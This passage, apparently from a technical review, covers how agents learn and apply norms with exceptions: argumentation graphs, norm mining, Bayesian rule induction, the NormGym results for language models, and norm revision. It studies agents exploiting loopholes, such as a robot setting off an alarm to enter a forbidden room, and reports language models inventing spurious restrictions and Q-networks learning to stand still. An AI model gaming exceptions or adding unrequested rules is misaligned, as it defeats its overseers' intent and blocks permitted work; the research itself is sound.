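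A third version tested a way to correct the agent. An operator can switch each norm on or off, or let the agent use the graph of arguments to determine whether it applies. During training, Alcaraz randomly forced the speeding norm on, with a probability of 10 per cent, even when its exception held. The trained taxi respected these interventions, so an operator could restore the norm without retraining. The switch works only for norms included in training, so adding a norm requires more training. Changing an arrow in the graph generally does too, because the agent learned its values from the old graph.

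In the last version, a small piece of pavement was a shortcut. An agent with a margin of 1 took it, gaining reward but committing one violation, while the strict agent did not.

These results show that an agent can learn from signals that a graph produces. They are limited evidence of anything more, because Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching individual runs and didn't compare the system with others. The agent also stored its values in a table rather than a neural network, which Alcaraz leaves to future work.

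The avatars are no longer needed after training, and Alcaraz suggests removing them to protect the parties' private information. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied, but they would need authorization, as police need a warrant to search a house. An auditor without such access would have only the learned numbers.

### Finding the norm first

Writing arguments by hand takes time and expertise, and people may overlook exceptions. Alcaraz therefore proposes to learn the graphs from recorded decisions. The algorithm needs the norm those decisions are about as an input, and it relies on norm mining, the search for norms in behaviour or documents, to supply it.

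*Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of such methods and found weaknesses in scalability, adaptability and real-world use. Alcaraz's dissertation sorts the methods by their source of information. Some programs observe other agents, some learn by trial and error, some ask other agents, and some analyse databases, contracts or free text.

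Observation is safe but often misses prohibitions, because a program can't observe violations of a rule that everybody obeys. Trial and error can find them, but the program has to break rules to do so. Sanctions are another clue to what is prohibited. Programs that read text can find prohibitions directly, with mixed accuracy. One tool that searched bug reports from software projects for norms found 74 per cent of them, and 73 per cent of the passages it flagged actually contained norms.

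Many methods can't distinguish a shared norm from a personal habit. Alcaraz advises against using these methods with π-NoCCHIO, since people have many habits. Distinguishing the two by observing a single agent's behaviour remains an open problem.

### How ARIA builds a graph

Once someone has identified the norm, the ARIA algorithm searches for its exceptions. Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc (2025) first presented ARIA in *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* as a way to explain the decisions of existing black-box systems. *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs* describes another method that learns attacks between arguments from labelled examples, but its arguments are small rules with a premise and a conclusion.

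ARIA's input is a table of cases, each with a yes-or-no decision. Every possible value of every attribute, such as "alarm: sounding", becomes a potential argument. Another argument, the target, stands for the decision. The finished graph, called the universal graph, covers all cases. To predict the decision in a case, the program removes every argument that isn't true in that case. This leaves the contextual graph, and the prediction is yes if the target is in its grounded extension.

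Suppose the delivery robot's owners have recorded 100 decisions about whether it must stay out of the private room. It had to stay out in the 94 cases without an alarm and was allowed to enter in the 5 cases with a real alarm. In the remaining case, the alarm was sounding because of a test, and the robot had to stay out.

ARIA starts with a graph containing only the target, which predicts yes every time and makes 5 errors. It then tries graphs that differ by one attack. Letting "alarm sounding" attack the target corrects all 5 errors but makes the prediction for the alarm test wrong. Letting "test under way" attack "alarm sounding" corrects that prediction. The graph now has two arrows, one for the exception and one for the exception to it.

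The search prefers graphs with a low value of

number of errors + number of attacks / (number of possible arguments)².

With 6 possible arguments, the three graphs score 5, 1.03 and 0.06. The fraction always stays below 1, so correcting one error outweighs any number of extra arrows. This lets ARIA learn an exception from a single case, even though a preference for short rules might remove that exception. But ARIA may also learn an exception from a single record in which the robot's owners made a mistake.

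The graph also contains a fixed argument that can only attack the target. A fact that attacks this argument counts in favour of the decision. This basic graph cannot represent some conditions, such as "exactly one of these two facts is true", so one variant of ARIA adds arguments that represent absent facts, and another adds arrows that represent support.

### Accuracy on standard datasets

Alcaraz compared the three versions with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Each learned from 70 per cent of the data and predicted the rest. ARIA's search lasted 100 steps. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

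| Dataset | Records | Possible arguments | Support vector machine | ARIA | With absent facts | With support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 34 | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 56 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 80 | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 26 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 178 | 80 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
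| Thyroid cancer | 383 | 65 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA averaged 91.5 per cent and the support vector machine 89.5, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease dataset. On the other five datasets, ARIA averaged 93.9 per cent and the support vector machine 95.9. The support vector machine did so badly on heart disease that its settings may be part of the reason. ARIA is slightly less accurate on most of this data, which seems a reasonable trade for a graph that people can inspect. The version with support arrows did poorly on heart disease because it fitted the training data too closely.

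None of these datasets records how people apply a norm. Alcaraz also didn't use ARIA to produce the arguments for the taxi, so the experiments don't show whether a graph learned from people's decisions would lead an agent to apply their exceptions.

### Can people read the graphs?

The closest thing to a normative test used 200 cases based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. In one scenario, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. ARIA's graph and the version with support arrows both favour sparing the two who are crossing legally.

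An existing method for explaining grounded extensions produced two reasons from the first graph: the pair were crossing legally, and both groups had the same number of children. From the second graph, it produced only the legal crossing, because nothing in that graph can override it. The graphs therefore differ on whether children can create an exception, yet both predicted 98.4 per cent of the test decisions correctly. An auditor who read only one graph would have no reason to suspect that the data supported another set of exceptions equally well.

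A contextual graph is usually easier to read than the universal one, since it leaves out everything that isn't true in the case. But an auditor who wants to know all the exceptions needs the universal graph. ARIA adds at most one attack per step, so a 100-step search produces at most 100 attacks. That is still a lot to follow by eye, and the scoring formula does little to limit the number. Alcaraz reports the accuracy of the graphs but not their typical size.

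The arguments can also be hard to interpret. ARIA divides numerical attributes into six intervals, which may not correspond to any distinction people make. Alcaraz recommends that experts define categories such as "above average" instead.

One of the dissertation's research questions was how to make norms and exceptions intelligible, but nobody tested whether people could use the graphs to predict a decision or find a mistake. Alcaraz leaves an in-depth study of intelligibility to future work and concedes that formal argumentation is hard for non-experts to understand.

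### Creating one's own exception

The taxi that waited for evening broke no rule, but the taxi company's exception was hardly meant for it. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this norm avoidance, where an agent follows the letter of a norm but uses a loophole to get around its purpose. The dissertation gives a human example from the Covid-19 lockdowns, when some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

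The delivery robot could do the same with its fire-alarm exception. Suppose its route passes an alarm button, and pressing the button loses the robot 1 point for the delay.

| Plan | Violations | Entries under an exception the robot caused | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room without an alarm | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then cross | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that puts norms first and reward second will press the button, because the rule depends on whether the alarm is sounding, regardless of who set it off. Any exception creates this incentive if the agent can bring about its conditions, even if the exception exists only in a reward function. If the exception is written down, an auditor can at least check which conditions the agent controls. In the taxi's graph, the auditor might identify lateness as one such condition, and notice that the taxi could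 also stop on the road legally by moving away from the car park.

Alcaraz's definition starts from an agent that acts against a norm while an exception is in force. This counts as avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses. It may have had no compliant way to reach its goal after something outside its control triggered the exception. Or it may have triggered the exception itself on a compliant path to a goal that it couldn't reach otherwise. (The dissertation's wording seems to demand both excuses at once, but its test cases treat one as enough.)

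To apply this, the agent learns how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Alcaraz then adds a criterion to the strict order, so that the agent first minimises violations, then minimises acts against norms whose exceptions it caused, and only then maximises reward. The robot rejects the first plan because of the violation and the second because of the alarm, so it takes the detour.

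### Legitimate uses of an exception

Two other versions also depend on which goals the agent can reach. The "compliant" version prefers a path that follows the norm even when the agent isn't to blame for the exception. The "opportunist" version does this too, but excuses an agent that triggered the exception on a compliant path to another goal. Alcaraz tested all three versions, and an agent that only maximises reward, on six small problems. The table shows which behaved as intended.

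| Situation | Intended behaviour | Reward only | Basic | Compliant | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A household could use too little shared energy so that it may buy and store more from the grid | Use the normal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
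| A household gives shared energy to its neighbours, which also allows it to buy from the grid | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram could wait for more passengers, then speed because it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a separate goal | Wait, then keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

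Mitigation can take away a legitimate use of an exception, as it does for the generous household. The basic and compliant versions share the energy but then refuse to buy any, because the household caused its own shortage. Alcaraz considers buying acceptable here, but suggests the compliant version to anyone who disagrees.

The opportunist version gets all six right, but it depends on the designers' list of goals. If the delivery robot notices smoke and sounds the alarm, it is responsible for the exception. Unless reporting fires is on its list, it will then stay out of the private room during a real fire, even if it is needed there. A goal on the list can also become a pretext. If the corridor is closed and the robot's goals include testing the alarm once a week, it could run the test just when it needs to cross the room, and the opportunist version would allow the crossing.

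The six problems are tiny and involve no chance, and Alcaraz didn't test whether the new criteria would stop the taxi from waiting for evening. The criteria also apply to each agent separately, so, as Alcaraz points out, two agents could trigger each other's exceptions and neither would be responsible for the one it used.

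## Norms inferred from other agents' behaviour and sanctions

ARIA can search for the exceptions to a norm only after someone has identified the norm. When a delivery robot moves to a building where other robots already work, there may be nobody to identify the norms for it, but it can observe where the others go and what happens when one breaks a rule. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems have developed ways for a newcomer to turn these observations into explicit rules. Unlike algorithms that infer constraints from expert demonstrations, the newcomer has to learn from many agents that have different goals, and some of those agents misbehave.

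### Working back from a sanction

A sanction is a reaction that discourages some behaviour, such as a fine or an angry shout. In 2013, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* presented an algorithm that infers prohibitions from sanctions. In its main example, software agents in a simulated park move around, eat and litter, and a few of them shout at litterers. A newcomer recognises the shouting as a sanction but doesn't know the reason for it. Each time it sees a sanction, it records the offender's last three actions. It then counts how often each action and sequence of actions appears in these records, and keeps the frequent ones as candidate prohibitions.

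In a worked example with ten sanctions, the offender had both eaten and littered before every one, so both actions scored 100 per cent, while moving scored 40. A newcomer can't tell from these counts which action is forbidden, so it asks another agent. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of which punished litterers, everyone had identified the norm after 7 rounds if they could ask any agent that knew it, and after 91 rounds if they could ask only the punishers. The answers are useful only if the agents giving them are honest.

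It can also be hard to tell whether a sanction has occurred. *Norm violation in online communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2020) studies Stack Overflow, a programming site where moderators usually remove comments that only say thank you, because they clutter the site. Of the comments collected from 2 December 2019, 3,221 had disappeared by mid-February. Each could have been deleted by a moderator or by the person who posted it, so a newcomer who noticed a missing comment wouldn't know whether anyone had broken a norm.

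Norms are hardest to learn from sanctions when everyone obeys them. Suppose an agent in a park has inferred a norm against littering from seeing people shouted at for it. When the agent no longer observes any sanctions, it removes the norm from its list, although the shouting may have stopped because nobody litters any more.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, infer prohibitions from what agents avoid. A newcomer to a community knows all the plans its agents can use. It infers an agent's goal from the agent's actions, then generates the other plans that would have achieved that goal. Anything that appears only in those other plans is a possible prohibition. In their example of a ban on travelling via London, the newcomer would see people flying from Aberdeen to Paris by other routes and would add London to its list of possible prohibitions. An extended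 version tolerates occasional violations by comparing how often agents avoid a place with how often they visit it.

This method, like the delivery robot's value table, can't distinguish the forbidden room from the muddy yard. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can cause this kind of error, and that their notation can't express contrary-to-duty obligations. *A Bayesian approach to norm identification* (2016), by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, came after the first version of this work. Its method learned from both compliance and violations, and needed fewer observations than the methods it was compared with.

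### From ten avoidances to 80 per cent

A Bayesian learner gives each possible norm a probability and adjusts it after every observation. Suppose a robot that has no norm about a certain zone avoids it on 70 per cent of trips anyway, because most routes don't lead there. A robot that follows a norm against entering always avoids it. Before observing anyone, the newcomer gives the norm a probability of 10 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After n independent trips that all avoid the zone, the probability of the norm is

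0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ).

One trip raises it from 10 to 14 per cent, five trips raise it to 40, and ten raise it to 80. Passing 95 per cent takes 15 trips.

If the newcomer knows about the mud, it can also account for it in this calculation. If robots would avoid a muddy zone on 99 per cent of trips even without a norm, ten avoidances raise the probability of a norm only to 11 per cent. Trips are also weaker evidence if they aren't independent, for instance because one robot repeats the same route every day.

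With these assumptions, a single entry would reduce the probability to zero, because a norm-follower never enters. A more realistic assumption is that norm-followers enter on 2 per cent of trips. Ten avoidances then raise the probability to 76 per cent, and a subsequent entry lowers it to 18 per cent.

### Apples, rivers and 68 possible norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn in this way. The agents pick apples worth 1 point each in a simulated world. Apples grow back more slowly where few are left and when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

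A prohibition in their rule language consists of an action and a resulting state, as in "don't move to a cell that has an apple and is in someone else's territory". An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, clean it within 20 steps". The language has no separate permissions, so any exception must be part of a rule's conditions. The researchers generated 68 possible norms by combining a few facts and thresholds. A learner initially gives each norm a probability of 5 per cent.

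The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own goals. For each possible norm, it uses a planner to estimate how likely the others' actions would be if they followed it. The model also assumes that agents sometimes choose poorly, so one violation doesn't rule a norm out. Considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too long, so the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force.

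The agents have two ways of acting on norms they are unsure about. With thresholding, an agent follows every norm whose probability is at least 95 per cent. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps, then draws again. When an obligation is triggered, the agent stops picking apples and works towards the obligation's goal. If several are triggered, it deals with them in the order they were triggered, regardless of their importance. When planning, the agent subtracts 1 point for breaking a prohibition, the same as the value of an apple, so it still weighs the prohibition against rewards even though the norm is written down.

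In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned from sanctions without a planner had needed millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which reached an average probability of only 40 per cent. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to make the payment and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

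The learner also acquired many norms that the others weren't following. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the five real norms, but these made up only 32 per cent of the rules to which it gave a probability of at least 95 per cent, or roughly 4 rules out of 13. When the community had only one norm, the share fell to 6 per cent. Some of the extra rules are harmless because they follow from real ones. For example, a cleaner who must act when the river is 30 per cent dirty must also act when it is 40 per cent dirty. Other rules are wrong. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55 per cent dirty, which led some learners to conclude that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that.

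### Reading a rule with a probability

An auditor can read this learner's norms as a list, with a probability for each, and the agent plans from this list. If the auditor deletes a norm, the agent will stop following it once it has replanned. Further observations could bring the norm back. To prevent this, the auditor can set its probability to exactly zero, which Bayesian updating never changes.

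But the confidence figures are much too high, partly because the learner doesn't compare the rules with each other. Suppose the newcomer to the delivery building considers two rules, "never enter the zone" and "never enter the zone unless the alarm is sounding". It sees other robots avoid the zone ten times, all without an alarm. If it updates each rule separately, its confidence in each rises from 10 to 80 per cent. If it instead considers them together and assumes that at most one is in force, its confidence in each rises to only 45 per cent. Ten more days without an alarm wouldn't help it choose between them. It would need to see what the other robots do during an alarm.

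If the rule language has no term for the alarm, the newcomer becomes 80 per cent sure of the first rule, even if the second is the real one. The figure means only that the rule explains the behaviour better than having no norm does. An auditor therefore needs to know which rules the newcomer could have considered, as well as which one it chose.

### Norms without their original followers

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive when a community's members are gradually replaced. They simulated six agents, two in each role, and started with three that knew the norms. When an agent reached the end of its life, a newcomer took over its role, again initially assigning each norm a probability of 5 per cent.

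The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. With lives that short, the community forgot all its obligations, and even lives of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them. Newcomers can learn a prohibition that applies to everyone by watching any agent, but a new cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. These agents also used sampling, so they sometimes dropped an obligation halfway through and went back to picking apples, which gave newcomers less to learn from.

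New norms could also arise by accident. Three agents that started without any norms came to agree on several, many of them pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. An agent tried out a possible norm, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norm existed. Nobody imposed a sanction in any of these experiments. An auditor of such a community would have to check its norms regularly, because they can change without anyone editing them.

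### Fifty arbitrary norms

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of possible rules, since it can write down any rule. It may also have learned many human norms from its training data, which makes it hard to test whether it can learn new ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that real groups enforce arbitrary rules as well as useful ones, and that their sanctions often don't indicate which rule someone broke. It reports that learning such rules from observation alone is especially hard for language models.

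Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested this with 50 invented norms. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a bank, where five to nine others are already pursuing their own goals. It has to reach one target and then leave. The norms come in four families:

- Access (12 norms) concerns where agents may go, for example that nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure (11) concerns how or when they act, for example that they may move only on even-numbered turns.
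- Coordination (16) concerns the shape of the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation (11) concerns shared resources, for example that people in orange shirts must sit in the top left.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café under one hidden norm. Any agent that breaks it gets a red X, visible to everyone, for one step. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At each step, the language model chooses a move and writes its current guess at the norm, with its confidence.

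The researchers then freeze the final guess and give it to the model in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both parts of its task without a violation. The next table shows the success rates in per cent. The last column gives the share of goals reached in the café, with or without violations.

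| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in new places | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Deep Q-network, better of two designs | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
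| Planner that knows the norm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Success fell only slightly in new places, which suggests that the models had learned more than a safe route through the café.

The human figure somewhat overstates how well a typical person would do, because the researchers counted only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. The researchers wanted to show that the tasks were solvable, and the figure does show that.

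The deep Q-networks trained for a million steps on each norm, losing 20 points for a violation and gaining 10 for each goal. In the café tests, they spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting, and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the episodes. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler design reached every goal, but did so without a violation in only 6.7 per cent of episodes. The networks had mostly learned from the penalties to stand still, just as the Pac-Man agent learned to hide when penalties were large.

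### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' written guesses improved during about the first 50 steps, then hardly changed, although the models kept breaking the norm. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most of the human participants reported learning by watching others, or by both watching and making their own mistakes.

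In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept its rule until it received a penalty itself.

The design of the test may explain part of this. The model's memory covers its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was penalised. A red X on another agent appears only in the current image, so the model loses that evidence unless it mentions the X in its reasoning. A fairer comparison would record all agents' penalties in the same way.

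Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying other agents. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still had a perfect record on six norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. It never mistook the habit for the norm, but in one of the door cases it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

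Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy on that task from 53 to 80 per cent, but the model still never succeeded in the full test. Training it both to judge others' moves and to choose its own raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Even then, it hardly revised its guesses after observing other agents.

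### What the models wrote down

Each model's final guess is the closest thing it has to a norm base. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split these guesses into separate rules and compare each one with the real norm. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote, 43 per cent were spurious, meaning that the real norm neither stated nor implied them. Another 29 per cent only repeated the task instructions, such as avoiding collisions. The remaining 28 per cent were correct, partly correct or the opposite of the truth. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34 per cent of them were correct or partly correct.

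In one case, the norm was that the queue must bend to the left of the counter. Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly, including where to join it and when to move forward. It then added requirements that were not part of the norm, saying that people must take a particular route to the exit and keep clear of the queue lane, the doorways and a display area.

These percentages don't measure how often a model found the norm. Each community had only one norm, and Claude Opus 5 often wrote four or more rules, so a list with the right rule and three others would count as 25 per cent correct. Claude Opus 5 also obeyed the norms more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, despite its longer lists. Another weakness is that one of the models under test assigned the labels. Human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of its judgements in a related task, scoring whole guesses for accuracy, but they had already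 seen its scores and reasons. They didn't check the labels for individual rules.

Even so, an auditor who reads such a list has no good way to tell which norm is real. A spurious prohibition can also last a long time, because nobody punishes an agent for being too careful. The agent could discover the mistake by noticing that others break the supposed rule without penalty, but the models used this evidence least.

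The auditor also needs to know whether the agent follows the rules it has written. In the tests, the model receives its final guess along with an instruction to apply it, so the text probably affects its behaviour. But Li and colleagues compared the written rules with the real norm, not with the model's conduct, and didn't report whether Claude Opus 5 stayed out of the areas it had invented restrictions for. An auditor could test this by deleting one rule, running the same episodes again and checking whether the model takes a different route. Until someone does this, an agent's stated norms remain hypotheses about its own behaviour as well as about the community's norms.

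Norms were also easier to infer in the tests than in most real communities. There was one norm at a time, it never changed, and every violation brought an immediate and visible penalty. The tests therefore don't show how the models would describe a conflict between two norms.

A Bayesian learner would have made better use of the 173 unpunished moves. Suppose, as for the zone, that agents make such a move 2 per cent of the time if there is a norm against it and 30 per cent of the time if there isn't. Two moves would then divide the odds of the norm by 225. But the learner could test this rule only if the language in which it expresses rules included distances and groups, whereas a language model can propose such a rule without being given those terms in advance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest combining the two, with a language model supplying the initial probabilities of the norms and the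 learner updating them from what it observes.

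## Three ways to correct a learned norm or the policy that breaks it

If an auditor finds a rule in an agent's list that no norm supports, deleting it may be enough. But a rule can also be roughly right and have its boundary in the wrong place, or fail to cover a situation that nobody has met yet. Sometimes the rule is fine and the trained agent breaks it. Researchers have built remedies for all of these faults: a program that rewrites a norm from examples, a network that learns from a written rule as well as from behaviour, and a planner that overrides an agent's next few actions.

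### Revising a norm from good and bad runs

The people who run a shared system often know what outcome they want but can't directly forbid the opposite. A road authority may want low emissions, for example, but drivers control their speed, not the reading on a sensor. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates the goal from the norm. Someone judges whole runs of the system by the goal, and a program adjusts the norm to match those judgements.

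Each norm is a prohibition with three parts: a condition that switches it on, a prohibited state, and a deadline that switches it off. One example is "if a car enters the second kilometre of the highway, it must not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh". A run violates the norm if the condition holds at some step, the prohibited state holds at that step or a later one, and the deadline does not hold at either step or any step between them. Repeated violations in the same run count as one.

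Suppose delivery robots drive along a corridor of offices, through a lobby and out of the front door. Under the norm, a robot that has entered the corridor must not exceed 5 km/h until it reaches the lobby. The managers label a run bad if somebody complained about it and good otherwise.

| Run | Speed in corridor (km/h) | Speed in lobby (km/h) | Label | Under the norm | The norm is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
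| 1 | 4 | 4 | Good | Complies | Right |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Bad | Complies | Too lax |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Good | Violates | Too strict |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Bad | Violates | Right |

The norm classifies two of the four runs correctly. Raising the limit to 7 km/h stops it from wrongly flagging run 3, but it still misses the violation in run 2. Moving the deadline from the lobby to the front door fixes run 2 but not run 3. With both changes, the norm classifies all four runs correctly. It would also do so with a limit of 6 km/h and the later deadline, so these runs give the managers no reason to prefer one limit to the other.

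Dell'Anna and colleagues call a revision that forbids less a weakening and one that forbids more a strengthening. An alteration may do both, as it does here. Finding the best revision is hard in general. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any norm of this form classifies every run in a labelled set correctly. Finding a minimal revision is also NP-complete.

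Their program revises a norm by collecting facts that occur in the recorded runs and attaching them to parts of the norm, with "and" to narrow a part or "or" to broaden it. To weaken a norm, for example, it uses facts from the steps where runs broke the norm to narrow the prohibited state. It caps the number of combinations, which keeps the running time polynomial but means it can miss a better norm. It then picks the candidate that classifies the most runs correctly.

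Dell'Anna and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-kilometre highway with cars and trucks. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A run was labelled good if the vehicle never emitted more than 100 grams of CO₂ per second and finished within 450 seconds, but the program received only the labels. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 vehicles drove under a randomly chosen speed norm, which the program then revised. On average, the original norms classified 54 per cent of the runs correctly.

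| Revision | Runs sorted correctly | With a candidate picked at random | Bad runs allowed (change in points) | Good runs forbidden (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 56% | 52% | 0 | −2 |
| Strengthening | 75% | 51% | −24 | +3 |
| Alteration | 78% | 51% | −26 | +2 |

Weakening achieved little because the random norms were mostly too lax. Nearly half of the runs were bad, but only about 7 per cent broke the norm. The results depend heavily on the final choice, as the column for random candidates shows. When a strengthened norm was picked at random, the share of good runs it forbade also rose by 25 points instead of 3.

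These percentages measure how well a new norm classifies runs that drivers made under the old one. Drivers who obey the new norm will drive differently. A strict limit can cause traffic jams, as some did in the simulation, and jams make trips too long. A revision that classifies the recorded runs accurately could therefore cause bad runs of a kind the records don't contain. The design allows for this because the system keeps collecting runs and can revise the norm again.

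Revising several norms separately can make them work worse together. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example with two norms and four runs. After separate revisions, one norm permits every run and the other forbids every run. The first norm sorts two runs correctly instead of one, and the second still sorts two correctly, but the number of runs that both sort correctly falls from one to none. The researchers therefore suggest scoring the norms together. However, their joint score gives full marks for a bad run only if the run violates every norm. For the delivery robot, a run that was bad because of speeding would get full marks only if the robot had also broken the rule about the private room. This scoring makes sense for norms with a shared purpose, but not for a list of unrelated prohibitions.

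### Adding a written rule to learned permissions

Labelled runs help only with situations that somebody has recorded. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) trains a network to learn a norm from the behaviour of drivers who obey it, and adds a written rule for a situation those drivers never encountered.

The network learns a permission relation. For each situation s and each situation s′ that could come next, it gives a number A[s, s′] between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). This is a graded version of the ideal worlds of deontic logic. Something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in every permitted next situation, and permitted if it holds in at least one. With degrees of permission, the strength of an obligation to do p is the smallest value of

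1 − A[s, s′] + p(s′)

over all next situations, capped at 1, where p(s′) is 1 if p is true in s′ and 0 if it isn't.

Sulc works through the case of a car waiting at a red light. The car could go on waiting (permitted to degree 1), drive off once the light is green (0.9), or drive through on red (0.6). The rule is that a car doesn't move while the light is red. The first two options obey it, so they don't lower its strength. The third breaks it and contributes 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, so the rule holds only to degree 0.4. Training treats the missing 0.6 as an error and lowers the permission to drive through on red until it reaches about 0.03. The permission to drive off on green stays at 0.9. (The program replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust all the numbers.)

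A network could satisfy the same rule by forbidding everything. If no next situation were permitted, every obligation would hold trivially, as happens in standard deontic logic when there are no ideal worlds. Sulc therefore also requires that some move always be permitted, a condition logicians call seriality or axiom D.

The traffic experiment has 384 situations, each defined by the car's position, the light, the type of vehicle, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and whether an emergency vehicle is present. At each step, the car can stay or advance. The hidden norm allows a car to enter the crossing only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is present and no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres. It also forbids stopping on the crossing.

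The network learned from 300 simulated drivers who always complied. Pedestrians in these demonstrations crossed only on red, so no driver faced a green light with a pedestrian closer than 3 metres. The written rule correctly forbids a car from being on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, but it is incomplete because it doesn't mention pedestrians 1 or 2 metres away.

Sulc then tested several models on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. A model flags a move if it assigns the move a degree of permission below 0.5. The table gives the average percentages. "Lawful waits" are cases where a driver waited at a green light for a pedestrian.

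| Model | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Lawful waits flagged | Compliant drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the observed moves | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Network, demonstrations only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Same network, rule added as a filter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| Network trained with the rule and seriality | 100 | 29 | 24 | 20 |

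The network trained only on demonstrations never flagged a car driving at a pedestrian on a green light. Every driver in the demonstrations went on green, so the network had learned to rely on the light. The list of observed moves flagged these violations, but only because it forbids every move that isn't on it, including most of what careful drivers do.

Applying the rule as a filter fixes only the case that the rule describes. It also leaves a driver with no lawful move, since the rule forbids entering the crossing and the network has no examples of anyone waiting on green. Seriality solves this by requiring that some move always be permitted. If entering is forbidden, the network can then infer that waiting is permitted, even without an example.

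When Sulc added seriality to the training objective, the network in three of the five seeds met the requirement by permitting the forbidden move again. Sulc therefore fixed the permission for that move at zero, so that only a lawful move could satisfy the requirement.

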